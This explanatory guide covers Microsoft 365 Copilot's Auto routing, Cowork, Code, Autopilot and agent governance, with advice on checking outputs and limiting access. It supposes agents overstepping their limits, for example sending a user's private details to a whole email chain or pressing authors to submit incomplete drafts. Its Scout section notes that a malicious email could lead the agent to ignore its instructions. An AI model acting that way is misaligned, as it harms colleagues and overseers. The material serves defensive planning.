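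Microsoft does not explain in its announcements how much weight Auto gives to cost, or whether cost means the customer's bill, Microsoft's own computing costs or both. It has not published a list of which tasks go to which models. The decision model can also output a confidence level, which Microsoft advises developers to use to decide when a person should review a choice. It is unclear whether Copilot itself does this.

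The account manager is unlikely to know that Auto has picked an unsuitable model, but she may notice that the briefing skips one of her questions or describes the contract in terms that would fit any customer. She can then rerun the difficult part at High effort or with a model she chooses, at additional cost. If the two versions give different renewal dates, at least one is wrong. Matching dates offer some reassurance, but both may be based on the same outdated contract, so she still needs to check the source.

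#### Splitting the work among subagents

For Frontier customers, Auto can also divide a complex job among subagents, which work at the same time, each using a model suited to its part. Cowork then combines their results. In Microsoft's example, subagents research all of a company's competitors in parallel and the user receives a single brief. For the renewal, one subagent might go through the contract while another reads the complaints and a third looks at the sales figures.

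Microsoft does not describe what Cowork does when two subagents reach conflicting conclusions. One might take the number of users from the contract and another from last month's invoice, and both numbers could be correct for their purpose. The account manager should check especially carefully any facts that appear in more than one part of the result, such as dates, prices and quantities. If the briefing and the slides have different numbers, she should go back to the documents rather than just ask Copilot to make them match.

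#### What the 90% figure means

Nadella said on Microsoft's 28 October earnings call that 90% of Copilot queries used Auto (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He argued that routing makes models compete for every request and keeps customers from depending on one supplier.

The figure shows that most requests go through Auto, but not that Auto chose the best model or that people preferred it after trying others. Auto's share would likely be high even if it were only adequate, because many users never change the app's initial setting and some work for organisations that restrict the choice.

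A count of queries also doesn't show how much of the important work Auto handles. A question about the time of a meeting may count the same as a request for a complete customer briefing. People with difficult jobs might choose a model themselves much more often than average. The figure also predates the November version of Auto, which has subagents and a new decision model.

Nadella also reported that user satisfaction had risen nearly 20% in a quarter, to a record. Satisfaction is closer to a measure of quality, but the figure covers all of Copilot, and several things besides Auto changed in the same months. To judge Auto, Microsoft would need to compare its results, time, cost and number of errors with those of a fixed model on the same tasks.

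### Editing the briefing and slides

Cowork produces a Word document and a PowerPoint presentation, which the account manager can edit with Office in Copilot. The app saves the files in OneDrive and, according to Microsoft, carries all changes over to the regular Office apps. She can correct a slide title by hand, ask Copilot to shorten the next slide, and then continue in PowerPoint without making another copy.

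The figures need the closest check. Language models can write a plausible number that none of their sources supports, and a neat chart makes it look more reliable. Microsoft says that finance teams use Cowork to pull forecasts from several workbooks into one memo for the board. That is a good use of Cowork, but a figure that combines several workbooks is hard to trace. The account manager should find the original cell or document for every number she plans to show the customer, and check the period and the unit. If Copilot calculated a percentage, she can repeat the calculation. She should remove any figure without a source from the slide.

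Copilot can also make changes that nobody asked for. This matters more in a shared file because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *‘A new OS for work’*, Copilot edits real files that colleagues may be working on at the same time. If she asks Copilot to update the account team's sales workbook and it overwrites a formula, her colleagues get the error too.

In early November, Microsoft added links in Copilot's Excel replies that lead straight to the sheets, tables, ranges and charts Copilot has created or changed. Before that, users had to read the reply and find the changes in the workbook themselves. They still have to judge whether the changes are correct. Microsoft announced the links for Copilot in Excel, so they may not appear when someone edits a workbook inside the Copilot app.

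For an important shared file, it is safer to have Copilot work on a copy, then check the changes before moving them to the original. If Copilot has already changed the original, OneDrive's version history lets her compare earlier versions and restore one. Restoring an old version of the whole file can also undo work colleagues have added since, so she should check for that first.

### Today, before the meeting

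By Thursday morning, the briefing may be out of date if the customer has sent another question overnight or a colleague has moved the meeting. The Today page is meant to catch such changes. It summarizes what needs attention and, without being asked, prepares drafts and proposals that the user can review and approve on the page.

People invited to the private preview can use Today in both Outlook and the Copilot app. Microsoft warns that the final design may differ.

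Today's list of priorities is useful because it leaves things out, but the main risk is that it leaves out an important message from the customer, which the account manager will miss if she has stopped looking at her inbox. For the first week or two, she could compare the page with her inbox and calendar each morning and note what it misses. She should also read the customer's message before approving a reply drafted by Today, because a polite, well-written reply can still answer the wrong question or promise a discount that she has no authority to give.

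### Workspaces and their memory

If the renewal turns into weeks of negotiation, the account manager can keep its files and decisions together in a project or a Workspace, both of which are in Home. A project mainly keeps one person's chats, tasks, instructions and results in one place. In a Workspace, a team can work on the files together, see who else is present and ask Copilot what has changed and what is still open. Projects are generally available, unlike the newest Workspace functions.

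Copilot can also remember things about a Workspace between sessions. Microsoft says it can save information such as details of the Workspace, working preferences and recurring instructions. In a screenshot Microsoft published, Copilot also lists key decisions and recorded tasks. The account team could tell Copilot once that briefings should fit on two pages and begin with unresolved complaints, instead of repeating this before every meeting.

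Saved memory can become outdated. Suppose the team decides in November to offer the customer a two-year contract, then changes its mind in a phone call. If nobody updates the Workspace, Copilot may still have the earlier decision in its memory and use it in the next set of slides. A user might notice a sentence in the slides that nobody asked for and that isn't in any current file.

Microsoft's screenshot suggests that the team can check what Copilot has saved by asking it. They could do this whenever the terms of the offer change, and correct anything that no longer applies. The team should also keep the current terms in a dated document in the Workspace, so that a new colleague can compare Copilot's answer with something a person wrote.

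## Building a small program with Code

Code turns a description in ordinary language into a working program. Microsoft made it for office workers who do not write software. Someone might use it to build a calculator for the value of a deal, an interactive dashboard or, as Millward reports, a widget that stays on the desktop. Constantin quotes Jared Spataro, who wrote that learning to build such things "is becoming as basic a skill as writing a memo". But most people who use Code can't read the program it writes the way they could read a memo from Copilot, so they have to judge it by using it, which reveals only some of its faults.

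### What Code shares with GitHub Copilot

Code shares technology with GitHub Copilot that lets an AI model write files, run them and correct its own errors. Unlike GitHub Copilot, Code starts with the user's emails, meetings, documents and chats, which it reaches through Work IQ (Microsoft, *Copilot Code*, 2026). Code can hide everything except the running program, so the user never has to see any code. The user also doesn't need a GitHub account, according to Quickenden's *Code in Microsoft 365 Copilot is here* (2026).

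Code does not replace GitHub Copilot for professional programmers, who usually start with software that already exists and that other people also change. GitHub Copilot fits into that process. It can take up a reported bug, propose a fix as a pull request (a set of changes that colleagues examine before accepting) and review other people's code. A team can also block any change that nobody has reviewed. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) adds that programmers can build their own tools on GitHub Copilot in six programming environments.

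Code can connect a project to a GitHub repository and open a draft pull request for engineers to review. This helps when a small tool becomes important to a whole department, provided the engineers agree to take it on.

### Choosing between a spreadsheet and a program

Suppose a facilities coordinator is organising an office move. He tracks about sixty tasks in an Excel workbook, each with an owner, a due date and a status. Twelve colleagues update it, and he spends part of every Monday chasing those who are late.

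If he were the only one using the list, he should stay with Excel. He can inspect a formula by clicking on it, and a colleague could take over the workbook without explanation. A program starts to make sense when many people enter information, need different views of it or need automatic reminders. Even then, a ready-made tool such as Microsoft Planner may be enough. The coordinator's best reason to use Code would be a rule that ordinary planning tools handle badly, for example that nobody may mark a room as ready until both the electrician and the network team have signed it off.

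A tracker is also a sensible first project because he knows the right answers. In Microsoft's more ambitious example, a business leader builds a simulation to decide which markets to invest in, "without a development budget or engineering experts". If that program miscalculates the return on an investment, the leader may have nothing to check the figure against.

### Describing the tracker

The coordinator opens the Code tab, which appears only if his IT department has enabled Code and allowed it to spend Copilot Credits. Quickenden suggests asking for "an interactive project tracker with status filters and email alerts". That is enough to get a first version, but it doesn't specify, for example, who should get the alerts or whether a task due today counts as late.

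Code asks clarifying questions and uses Work IQ to fill in requirements the user left out. This saves typing, but Work IQ can pick up an outdated moving date, so the coordinator should ask Code to list its assumptions before it builds anything. He can also attach a written specification. One page is enough, with the statuses, the sign-off rule and two or three examples of what should happen.

Pasión por la tecnología's *Microsoft 365* (2026), a walkthrough by an independent blogger, shows how a user builds a small program with Code. The user first picks an effort level. Medium is the default, and higher levels use more credits. Code then writes a web application as a set of files in TypeScript, a common programming language, and the program takes shape on the screen as Code works. The user can ask for changes in conversation or edit the code directly. The walkthrough ends with publishing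 and sharing, but it does not test whether the finished program works correctly.

Cowork can also build programs, a function it gained in September, before Code reached its first customers. *How to Build an App in Copilot Cowork* (Quickenden, 2026) describes much the same procedure.

### Testing with invented tasks

Code runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a faulty program can do. The coordinator can safely press every button there, but the sandbox doesn't check whether the buttons do the right thing. Even in the sandbox, a faulty delete button can remove real tasks if he connects the tracker to the real task list and lets it make changes.

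He should therefore begin with about ten invented tasks and work out the correct results beforehand. One should be due today, one late but finished, and one without an owner. If the tracker reports four late tasks and he counted three, he has found a mistake without reading any code. He should send the test alerts only to himself, or his colleagues may get reminders about tasks that don't exist.

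Some faults will be obvious. Microsoft warned that App Builder, an earlier Copilot tool for making programs, could produce blank screens, errors and buttons that do not work, and advised users to ask the tool to fix them. The same approach makes sense in Code, but a fix can break something that worked before, so the coordinator should keep his ten tasks and repeat them all after every change.

### Connecting the tracker to real data

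A program can look finished while showing invented data. Microsoft's *Migrate apps created from Power Apps Vibe* (2026), a guide to moving programs out of another discontinued tool, warns that the agent "might create sample data" if the request does not name the real source. The guide covers programs built in Cowork and Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for making agents), but the coordinator should take the same precaution in Code by giving the exact address of the list he wants to use. He can then change one task in that list and check that the tracker changes too.

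The tracker also needs somewhere to keep its data. For most small teams, a list in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files, is the easiest choice because colleagues can open it without the program. Microsoft also offers Dataverse, a database for business applications, and, since November, a preview of storage in Fabric. However, the migration guide states that rebuilt programs cannot yet connect to Dataverse tables in an organisation's default environment. The October update of the guide still contained a note to confirm this with the engineers.

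With live data, the tracker is always as current as the list, but its mistakes also affect the list. As with a shared workbook, he should start with a copy, then give the tracker read-only access to the real list for a week before letting it make changes.

### Faults that testing does not reveal

Suppose the tracker also holds the removal firms' quotes, which only the coordinator and the finance manager should see. A well-made program would send the quotes only to those two people's browsers. Code could instead produce a program that sends them to everybody and merely hides them on the screen, which would look the same to the coordinator but let anyone with some technical knowledge find them.

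AI-written programs can work and still be unsafe. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler, Chibotaru and colleagues gave AI models 392 tasks, each to write the server side of a web application, the part that stores data and decides who may see it. They tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct program in 62% of cases. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

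In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested coding agents on 200 tasks that involved changing existing open-source software. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5%. These results probably overstate the usual danger, because the researchers picked tasks in which human programmers had previously introduced a security flaw.

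These percentages don't give an error rate for Code, because the models tested are more than a year old and current ones are much better at writing software. Microsoft also supplies the sign-in system for programs that users share, so Code has fewer chances to get that part wrong. But in both studies, many programs worked and were still unsafe, and they would have passed a non-programmer's tests. Microsoft does not appear to have published comparable results for Code.

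| Possible fault | Can the coordinator find it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A page stays blank or a button does nothing | Yes | Try every page and button |
| The number of late tasks is wrong | Yes | Compare it with the ten invented tasks |
| The tracker shows sample data | Yes | Change the real list and see whether the tracker follows |
| Two people edit a task and one change disappears | Partly | Ask two colleagues to edit the same task at once |
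| The program sends hidden data to the wrong people | No | Ask a programmer or security specialist to examine it |
| An attacker can make the program run unwanted commands | No | Ask a security specialist to test it |

Asking Copilot to review the program's security takes little effort and may turn up some flaws, but the coordinator can't tell whether the review missed anything. It is better to keep the quotes out of the tracker, in a separate file that only he and the finance manager can open, so that a fault in the tracker can't reveal them to anyone else.

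### Publishing on Copilot Managed Runtime

The coordinator can keep the tracker on his own computer if only he will use it. To share it, he publishes it to Copilot Managed Runtime, a hosting service. Without one, someone would have to rent a server, set up a sign-in page, install updates and fix the server when it fails.

Managed Runtime handles most of this work. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* (2026) explains that colleagues sign in through Entra, which already manages their work accounts. The program reaches company data only through connections that IT permits, and administrators can see every published program in one list. The service also keeps earlier versions of the code. The maker can prepare a change while colleagues keep using the current version.

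Microsoft describes this as hosting within the organisation's own tenant. The program still runs on Microsoft's computers, but in the organisation's separate area and under its rules for sign-in and data. For the coordinator, the main benefit is that outsiders can't open the tracker just by having its address. Hosting in the tenant does not mean anybody has checked the code, so the tracker could still miscount late tasks.

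Microsoft says that anyone in the organisation with permission to the underlying data can use a shared program. If the coordinator's list is open to the whole company, many more people than the twelve he has in mind may be able to use the tracker. Before he announces it, he should ask two colleagues to open the link, one who should have access and one who should not. Using a published program can also consume credits, so a wider audience may raise the bill.

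Professional teams usually keep a separate copy of their software for testing, with its own data. Niiranen, a consultant who specialises in Microsoft's tools for building business applications, points out in *One environment only* (2026) that Managed Runtime lacks this arrangement. Microsoft's migration guide confirms that makers cannot yet move programs made in Cowork and Copilot Studio to a test or production environment. The coordinator can prepare a new version without his colleagues seeing it, but if it uses the same SharePoint list as the published one, his test entries will appear in their tracker. He should test each new version on a copy of the list.

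Managed Runtime also accepts programs made with other companies' tools, such as the AI agent Manus. In *Copilot as a platform*, Niiranen (2026) argues that hosting these programs is Microsoft's real aim and that Code is only part of that aim. An organisation whose staff already build tools elsewhere might find Managed Runtime more useful than Code.

### Maintaining the tracker after its maker leaves

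A small program needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Someone may rename a column in the SharePoint list, or the company may add a second building. The coordinator can describe the change to Code, try it on his ten tasks and publish the new version. If he moves to another job, somebody else has to be able to do this.

Microsoft's announcements do not explain who takes over a program when its maker's account closes. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that people who build programs in Cowork and Copilot Studio work by default in a personal developer environment, separate from the shared one. This protects other people's work from a beginner's mistakes, but it also ties the program to one person. Administrators can find a published program in their list, though they may not know what it is supposed to do. The list won't include a program that exists only on the coordinator's laptop.

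He should therefore ask IT to give a second person edit access to the tracker, and he should keep its data on the team's SharePoint site instead of in his own OneDrive. The team also needs his original description, the ten test tasks with their expected results, and a note of what the tracker connects to, so that a successor could have Code rebuild the tracker if the original were lost. If the company uses GitHub, he can also store the code in a company repository.

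Microsoft may also discontinue the tool. It has already discontinued App Builder and Power Apps Vibe, as Niiranen (2026) reports in *From preview to preview*. People who had built programs in Vibe had until 30 November 2026 to move them. Microsoft planned an automatic transfer. To move a program manually, its maker had to download the code and have an agent build a new program from it. The data stayed in place, but the agent had to set up the connections again, and the maker had to check that the new program behaved like the old one.

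Code protects its users better than App Builder did because they can open the code, which App Builder hid. The coordinator should still be able to run the move from a spreadsheet if the tracker stops working. He could export the task list to Excel every Friday and keep the latest copy where the whole team can find it.

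## Giving continuing work to Autopilot

Microsoft designed Autopilot for continuing work, where the user sets a goal and the agent decides from day to day what to do about it. The office-move tracker can email a colleague whose task is late, because the coordinator asked for that rule, but it can't read the reply, notice that the electrician has postponed and work out who else needs to know. Somebody has to do that every week until the move is over.

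### How Autopilot differs from Cowork

*Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) distinguishes Autopilot from Chat and Cowork by how long the work lasts, with Autopilot handling a goal or responsibility for days or weeks.

That is a good first guide, but the two agents overlap. Cowork can also keep working with the laptop off, and its automations start without a new request. But those automations repeat a job the user has defined, while Autopilot watches for changes and picks the next job itself.

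| | Cowork | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the user provides | A task with a definite result | A goal, or a routine to keep up |
| What starts the work | A request, a schedule or a chosen event | Also changes the agent notices in mail, chats and channels |
| When it ends | When the result is ready | When the user ends it or the goal no longer applies |
| Example | A briefing for Thursday's meeting | Keeping an annual report on schedule until it goes to print |

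According to *New Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026), Autopilot also has its own identity, memory, computer and workspace. The separate identity means records can show when the agent, rather than its user, did something. The memory carries context from one conversation or project to the next. The computer is a machine in Microsoft's cloud, where the agent can open a browser and fill in forms.

Cowork is probably better for anyone who can describe the finished result, because they can check it as soon as it arrives, while ten weeks of work toward a goal is much harder to check.

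### From Lobster to Scout to Autopilot

Autopilot began with OpenClaw, the open-source agent underneath Scout. An OpenClaw agent runs continuously, remembers what it has done and acts for its owner. Early in 2026 Omar Shahine, a long-time Microsoft employee, used OpenClaw in his spare time to build an assistant he called Lobster. In an interview on Microsoft's Command Line site, he describes giving Lobster its own email address and Apple ID so he could text it. It handled travel arrangements and sent reminders to his family. He started with three agents, each with different access to tools, and eight weeks later he had nine.

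Microsoft then put Shahine in charge of bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365. Meanwhile, Jakob Werner, a Microsoft engineer, had built a desktop agent for colleagues, known internally as "Clawpilot". Thousands of employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks. Werner joined Shahine's team, and their work became Scout.

Older articles can be confusing because the meaning of "Autopilot" has changed. In May it was an internal name (Fortune, 2026). It then referred to a category that included Scout, and since September it has been the product's name.

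Scout also depended more on the user's own computer, where its desktop app gave it access to the browser and local files. Holguin's *Microsoft announced new autonomous AI agent based on OpenClaw for Microsoft 365* reports that it could run scripts and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) within set permissions. Autopilot runs in the cloud, though administrators can also allow it on devices the organisation manages. When it runs in the cloud, a bad command can't wipe the user's laptop, but the agent can still send an email it shouldn't.

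### What Microsoft kept and what it changed

Microsoft kept the features that made OpenClaw popular. The agent is always on, has memory, uses tools and acts without waiting for a prompt. Microsoft mostly changed what surrounds the agent.

For Scout, Microsoft brought in OpenClaw's software packages through a supply chain that it checks and signs. It ran the agent in a container, a closed-off environment, and treated that container as untrusted. Microsoft kept the agent's identity, access tokens and rules outside the container, and every tool use, model request and network connection had to pass through its controls. A malicious email might therefore cause the agent to ignore its instructions, but it could not change the agent's rules. The agent could still misuse anything those rules allowed.

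Microsoft also limited Scout's credentials to the current task and kept them out of logs. Purview, the company's data protection system, checked material before the agent sent or wrote it. An organisation could require a person to approve sensitive actions.

Microsoft took an autonomous agent and then secured it, as it says in its account of Scout. This seems to contradict Quickenden, who calls Autopilot fundamentally different from OpenClaw because Microsoft built it around corporate identity and permissions, instead of starting with an autonomous agent and working out how to secure it. It is unclear how much OpenClaw code remains in Autopilot.

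Organisations that want to host an agent themselves may eventually have another choice in OpenClaw Enterprise, an open-source system for governing such agents. Quickenden reports that in November it was still in development and meant only for internal pilots.

### Setting one up

Suppose a communications manager is producing her company's annual report. Eight departments must each send her a chapter, an outside designer will lay out the pages, and the printing company needs the files in ten weeks.

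Her IT department first has to give her access and turn on usage-based billing. She then selects "Create your Autopilot" in the Copilot app, picks its appearance and names it (Microsoft, *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent*, 2026). In its Ignite demonstration, Microsoft named an Autopilot Sebastian. A name like "Annual Report Agent" would be more useful, because a colleague who gets a reminder from Sebastian may think a new employee sent it.

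Users next set goals, either by choosing from Autopilot's suggestions or by writing their own in ordinary language. In September Herrera reported that users would also assign a role. Microsoft's November instructions cover only the name, appearance and goals, so the manager can put the role in the goal.

"Keep the annual report on schedule" would be too vague a goal. She should say where to find the deadlines, who may change them, how often the agent may remind someone, and what it should do if nobody answers. She should also set an end date, or the agent may keep looking for late chapters after the report has gone to print, at the company's expense.

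Autopilot then maps her commitments, the people she works with and her working patterns, and proposes a plan. It starts once she approves. Reviewing the plan is her best chance to catch a misunderstanding, because if it lists seven departments or relies on last year's schedule, she can correct it before anybody receives a message.

She should also check which sources Autopilot is connected to. It can work with Outlook, Teams and OneDrive, and with other business services through plugins. Like Cowork, it can't read unconnected systems, so it may report the layout as late even though the designer has finished it.

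#### How colleagues address it

Colleagues can mention the agent by name in Teams and Outlook, as they would a person. In one of Microsoft's examples, Autopilot responds to a single mention in a Teams thread by drafting a document that sets out a decision and booking a call for the group.

It is less clear whose instructions the agent follows. If the head of sales writes "@Annual Report Agent, our chapter is now due on the 20th", the agent could take this as a new deadline, a request or a piece of news. Microsoft's written instructions don't explain how the agent tells these apart. The manager can state in the goal that only she may change a date, then test this in the first week by asking a colleague to try changing one.

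### Which steps need her approval

Herrera's list of tasks for Autopilot includes tracking deadlines, reminding colleagues of their commitments and contacting partners. The annual report needs all three, but some are riskier than others. The risk depends partly on who is affected if the agent gets it wrong and whether she can undo the mistake.

| Step | Her approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read replies and list the late chapters | Not needed | Nothing changes, and she can check the list |
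| Block time in her own calendar | Not needed | She can delete the entry |
| Send a first reminder to a chapter's author | For the first two weeks | She needs to see whether the dates and tone are right |
| Send a second reminder, or copy in the author's manager | Always | It can damage a working relationship |
| Change a deadline | Always; she makes the change herself | Other people plan around it, and later reminders depend on it |
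| Write to the designer or printer | Always | An outside company may treat the message as a commitment |
| Submit the printing order | Always | It spends money |

In Microsoft's own example, Autopilot stops at a similar point. It finds receipts in the user's inbox, enters them in an expenses website and checks with the user before submitting the claim, while everything it has done is still easy to correct.

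However, the manager may not be able to enforce the rules in her table. Administrators control whether the agent's actions are approved automatically, and Microsoft doesn't document whether users can change this setting for each kind of action. If automatic approval is on, her rules may be only instructions in the goal, which the agent could misread or forget. She should ask IT about the setting before she connects Autopilot to anything outside the company.

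She also needs enough information to decide whether to approve an action. A request such as "Remind Finance?" is too vague to judge, so she should ask Autopilot to show the full message, the recipients and the document that gives the deadline.

### Why this worries IT administrators

Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, said that autonomy and flexibility are the hallmark of a good long-running agent and also make such agents "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin", Constantin reported.

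Administrators usually judge a program by what it will do. A script that sends the same email to the same list every Monday is easy to approve. Nobody can list in advance what an agent will do to keep a report on time, because the agent's value lies in responding to events that nobody foresaw. An administrator can restrict which files it opens and whom it contacts, but an agent allowed to email the whole finance department could still email it too many times.

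Restricting the agent further makes it safer but less useful. Werner says in the Command Line interview that his team needed controls that did not "restrict the possibilities down to nothing". Approvals also make the agent less useful, because they take the user's time. In the Ignite demonstration, Autopilot prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and queued them for the user to edit. At half a minute each, reading them would take twenty minutes. That may still be quicker than writing them, but a busy person will be tempted to approve the last thirty without reading them, and approval given that way offers no protection.

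Organisations can see records of the agent's actions through Agent 365. These help them find out afterwards what happened, but not recall a message from the printer's inbox. Letting Autopilot read widely but write only to its user would be sensible for a first trial. The organisation would learn whether the agent identifies the right things before anyone else has to deal with its mistakes.

### How a goal can go wrong over several weeks

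When a Cowork task fails, the person who asked for it usually sees the failure, but an agent that runs for weeks can make a small mistake and still be acting on it a month later.

Outdated memory is one cause, as it is in a Workspace. Shahine says he told ChatGPT that his daughter was 17 and his son was 13. A year later it still had the same ages, because it didn't distinguish facts that change with time from those that usually don't, like a name.

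Werner's answer was a memory that fades. Information grows stronger when the agent uses it often and gradually disappears when it goes unused. This keeps the memory from filling up with trivia, but it doesn't solve Shahine's problem. A child's age that comes up every week would stay in memory and still be wrong after the next birthday. Fading could also remove a rule that is important but rarely needed. If the manager says in week one that the legal department must see the final text, the agent may not need that rule until week nine. Microsoft described this design before it released Autopilot, and the current version may work differently. Either way, the manager should put such rules in the written goal.

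The agent can also follow the goal too literally. If the goal is to get all eight chapters in by 1 March, it might count a half-finished draft as a chapter, or press an author to submit before the annual figures are final. To avoid this, she could define a finished chapter as one the head of department has approved, and add that the agent should report a likely delay instead of pushing for an incomplete text.

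Unwanted messages may do more harm than a missed deadline. Werner worried that an agent might cancel a meeting and send its user's personal information to everyone in the email chain. Similarly, if the manager tells Autopilot that the finance chapter will be late because its author is on sick leave, the agent could send all the departments the reason along with the new date. The recipients are all entitled to know the date, so access rights alone might not stop the message. She should give Autopilot the new date without mentioning the illness.

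Errors can also build on one another. Suppose an author writes "I'll send it on Friday", meaning Friday of next week, but Autopilot records this Friday and puts that date in the weekly status email. The designer replies that Monday is reserved for the layout. The following week, Autopilot searches for the chapter's date and finds its own email and the designer's reply, which both seem to confirm the wrong date.

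Even a very reliable agent would have many chances to start such errors. If Autopilot made 25 small decisions a week and got 99% of them right, it would average two or three mistakes over ten weeks, with about an 8% chance of making none. These numbers are illustrative because Microsoft does not appear to have published an error rate for Autopilot. Most mistakes would do no harm if someone corrected them quickly. The manager can therefore keep the official schedule in a file that Autopilot can read but not edit, tell it to take dates only from that file, and check its status email against the file every week.

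### What early users have reported

The most detailed accounts come from people who built Autopilot or work for the company that sells it. Microsoft wrote in June that employees' early versions of Scout were taking on coordination and revealing risks sooner, but it gave no figures. Shahine's team has no traditional executive assistant, and its members use the prototypes throughout the day. Unlike the communications manager, they are also unusually well placed to notice and fix faults.

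The thousands of Clawpilot downloads show that employees were curious, but not how many still used it a month later or how often they had to apologise for what it did. Microsoft did not report how many of the 40 drafts in the Ignite demonstration the user could have sent unchanged, so their quality is hard to judge. Quickenden's article comments on the announcement and doesn't describe a trial of his own.

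Customers have had little time to find out more. Some could try Scout from June, but by 5 December even customers in Autopilot's private preview had had it for less than the ten weeks the annual report takes, and Frontier customers had had it for less than three. Microsoft does not appear to have published the testers' ratings that are meant to guide a broader release, so an organisation that joins now should choose a project whose deadlines a person is still tracking by hand.

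## Controlling what agents can see and do

Someone in IT has to approve the app before the communications manager can create her Autopilot. That person then answers for how agents use files that IT has never read, and for agents that other people have built. The work goes best in this order:

1. Correct who can open existing files.
2. Decide which staff may use which part of the app.
3. Register agents and name an owner for each.
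4. Limit what each agent may do.
5. Keep records of what agents do.
6. Review the records and the agents' access.
7. Withdraw access when an agent causes harm or nobody needs it any more.

File permissions come first because Copilot can search an employee's work files as soon as that employee has a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

### Whose permissions apply

In Chat and Cowork, as with the account manager's briefing, Copilot uses the permissions of the person who makes the request.

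Autopilot has its own identity. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* explains that such agents act on a person's behalf within permissions the organisation sets. Even with its own identity, Autopilot needs some of the manager's emails and files to track the annual report, and it also exchanges messages with colleagues who can't open that material. Before the agent joins a Teams channel, IT should have a colleague ask it what is in a harmless test file that only the manager can open.

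Agents that employees build for each other can work in a third way, with the permissions of the person who made them. If a payroll officer builds an agent that uses her sign-in and then shares the agent with the whole company, anyone who asks it a question may get an answer from the payroll files.

| What is acting | Whose permissions it uses | What IT should check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or Cowork | The user's | Which files the user can already open |
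| Autopilot | Those the organisation gives the agent | What the agent can read, and who can send it questions |
| An agent a colleague built | The user's, the agent's or its maker's, depending on the set-up | Whether the maker can see more than the people who use the agent |

### Oversharing

Oversharing often begins years before an organisation buys Copilot. For example, an HR assistant might give the whole company access to a folder because that is the quickest way to send a salary spreadsheet to two colleagues. Nobody else opens the spreadsheet, since nobody else knows where it is. When an employee later asks Copilot what team leaders earn, Work IQ finds it. This doesn't breach any permissions, because the employee always had access to the file.

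IT has to correct the permission itself, usually in SharePoint. Copilot and other agents cite SharePoint more than any other content source, according to a Microsoft post on content governance (2026). Administrators can ask the company's SharePoint Admin Agent, which is generally available, to find overshared sites. They can make the request in ordinary language, and the agent returns a list in order of priority. It also finds inactive sites and sites without an owner, which are likely places for a forgotten spreadsheet.

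The agent can identify sites that everyone in the company can open, but someone who knows the content has to judge whether everyone should have access, because a canteen menu and a redundancy plan can have identical permissions. Administrators should therefore ask each site's owner, starting with HR, finance, legal and senior management. If a site has no owner, they can remove company-wide access until someone explains why they need it.

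Afterwards, IT can sign in to a test account with an ordinary employee's access and ask Copilot about salaries, planned redundancies, passwords and customers' bank details. If Copilot finds any of these, the access needs correcting. An empty result is only mildly reassuring, because Copilot might still find something if the question were worded differently. Staff share new files every day, so IT should repeat the search and the test every few months.

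Oversharing matters more with agents than with Chat. An employee who finds a salary file may close it and tell HR, but an agent may put a figure from it into a report. Microsoft (2026) warned in its identity announcements at Ignite that agents inherit unnecessary privileges and lasting access, and that unresolved identity problems will become security problems with agents.

### Who may use which part

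Microsoft's own IT department ranks agents by risk, based on what they can do. Agents that only retrieve information and stay inside Microsoft 365 are at the lower-risk end, while those that act autonomously and communicate through several internal and external channels are at the higher-risk end. Applied to the Copilot app, that ranking suggests starting with Chat and leaving Autopilot until last.

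| Part | Who could start | What should be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Everyone with a licence | IT has corrected the most sensitive overshared sites |
| Cowork | A team that already checks its documents before sending them | IT has reviewed the plugins and shared skills |
| Code | Employees who have a colleague able to take over the program | The program uses invented or low-risk data |
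| Autopilot | A few volunteers | The agent can write only to its own user |

IT also needs a way to handle requests for other agents. Virtualization Review (2026) described in January how employees can request an agent, which administrators can then allow or block. Employees should explain in the request what the agent is for and what data it needs, because IT can judge little from its name and a marketing description.

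Administrators should also ask where the data goes. When Scout appeared in June, the consultancy blog ChangePilot pointed out that Scout sent some data outside Microsoft 365. Autopilot may be different, but a company with strict rules on where its data may go should get the answer in writing before the first trial.

### Personal and work data in one app

The merged app keeps data from an employee's personal and work accounts separate. Microsoft adds in its notice about the merger that its security, compliance and privacy controls for organisations have not changed.

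The employee can still move work data into his personal account himself. He might paste in a customer's complaint because that account was already open, or upload a contract to get a quick summary. Microsoft's separation can't prevent this, since the app handles the data like any other input. The company's rules and records for the work account don't cover the personal one, so IT may never find out.

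An employee can also expose his own private information by using his work account for personal questions. If he asks about a medical problem, his employer may be able to retrieve the conversation during an investigation.

An organisation that doesn't need personal accounts in the app can block them with Tenant Restrictions. This removes the most likely way for employees to put company information into a personal account on a work computer, but they can still do so on a private phone. Staff therefore need a short rule telling them to check the background colour before pasting or uploading anything, and to report a mistake the same day. They will report more mistakes if the first person to report one doesn't get into trouble.

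### Registering agents with Agent 365

Agent 365 gives IT a list of the organisation's agents. Entra manages identities and access for people and agents, and Purview protects data and records how Copilot and agents use it. Defender, Microsoft's security software, looks for threats and badly configured agents. *Agent 365*, Microsoft's presentation on the system, argues that the best way to manage agents is to extend the tools an organisation already uses to manage people.

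Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May, but Office Watch found in November that most of the functions for governing agents in Entra, Purview, Agent 365 and the device-management service Intune were still in preview.

| System | What it does for IT | What was still in preview in November |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Lists agents, their owners and their tools, and shows activity on supported platforms | A continuously updated risk rating; managing agents across several tenants |
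| Entra | Gives each person or agent an identity and controls what it can reach | Temporary access for agents; plans that apply one access policy in many places; identities for agents from other companies' platforms |
| Purview | Labels and protects data, and records Copilot and agent activity | The agent risk rating, which Purview also displays |

Administrators find the list [under "Agents" in the Microsoft 365 admin center]. According to Microsoft's instructions, they need a role that lets them manage Copilot or Agent 365 settings. Some functions appear only with the right licence.

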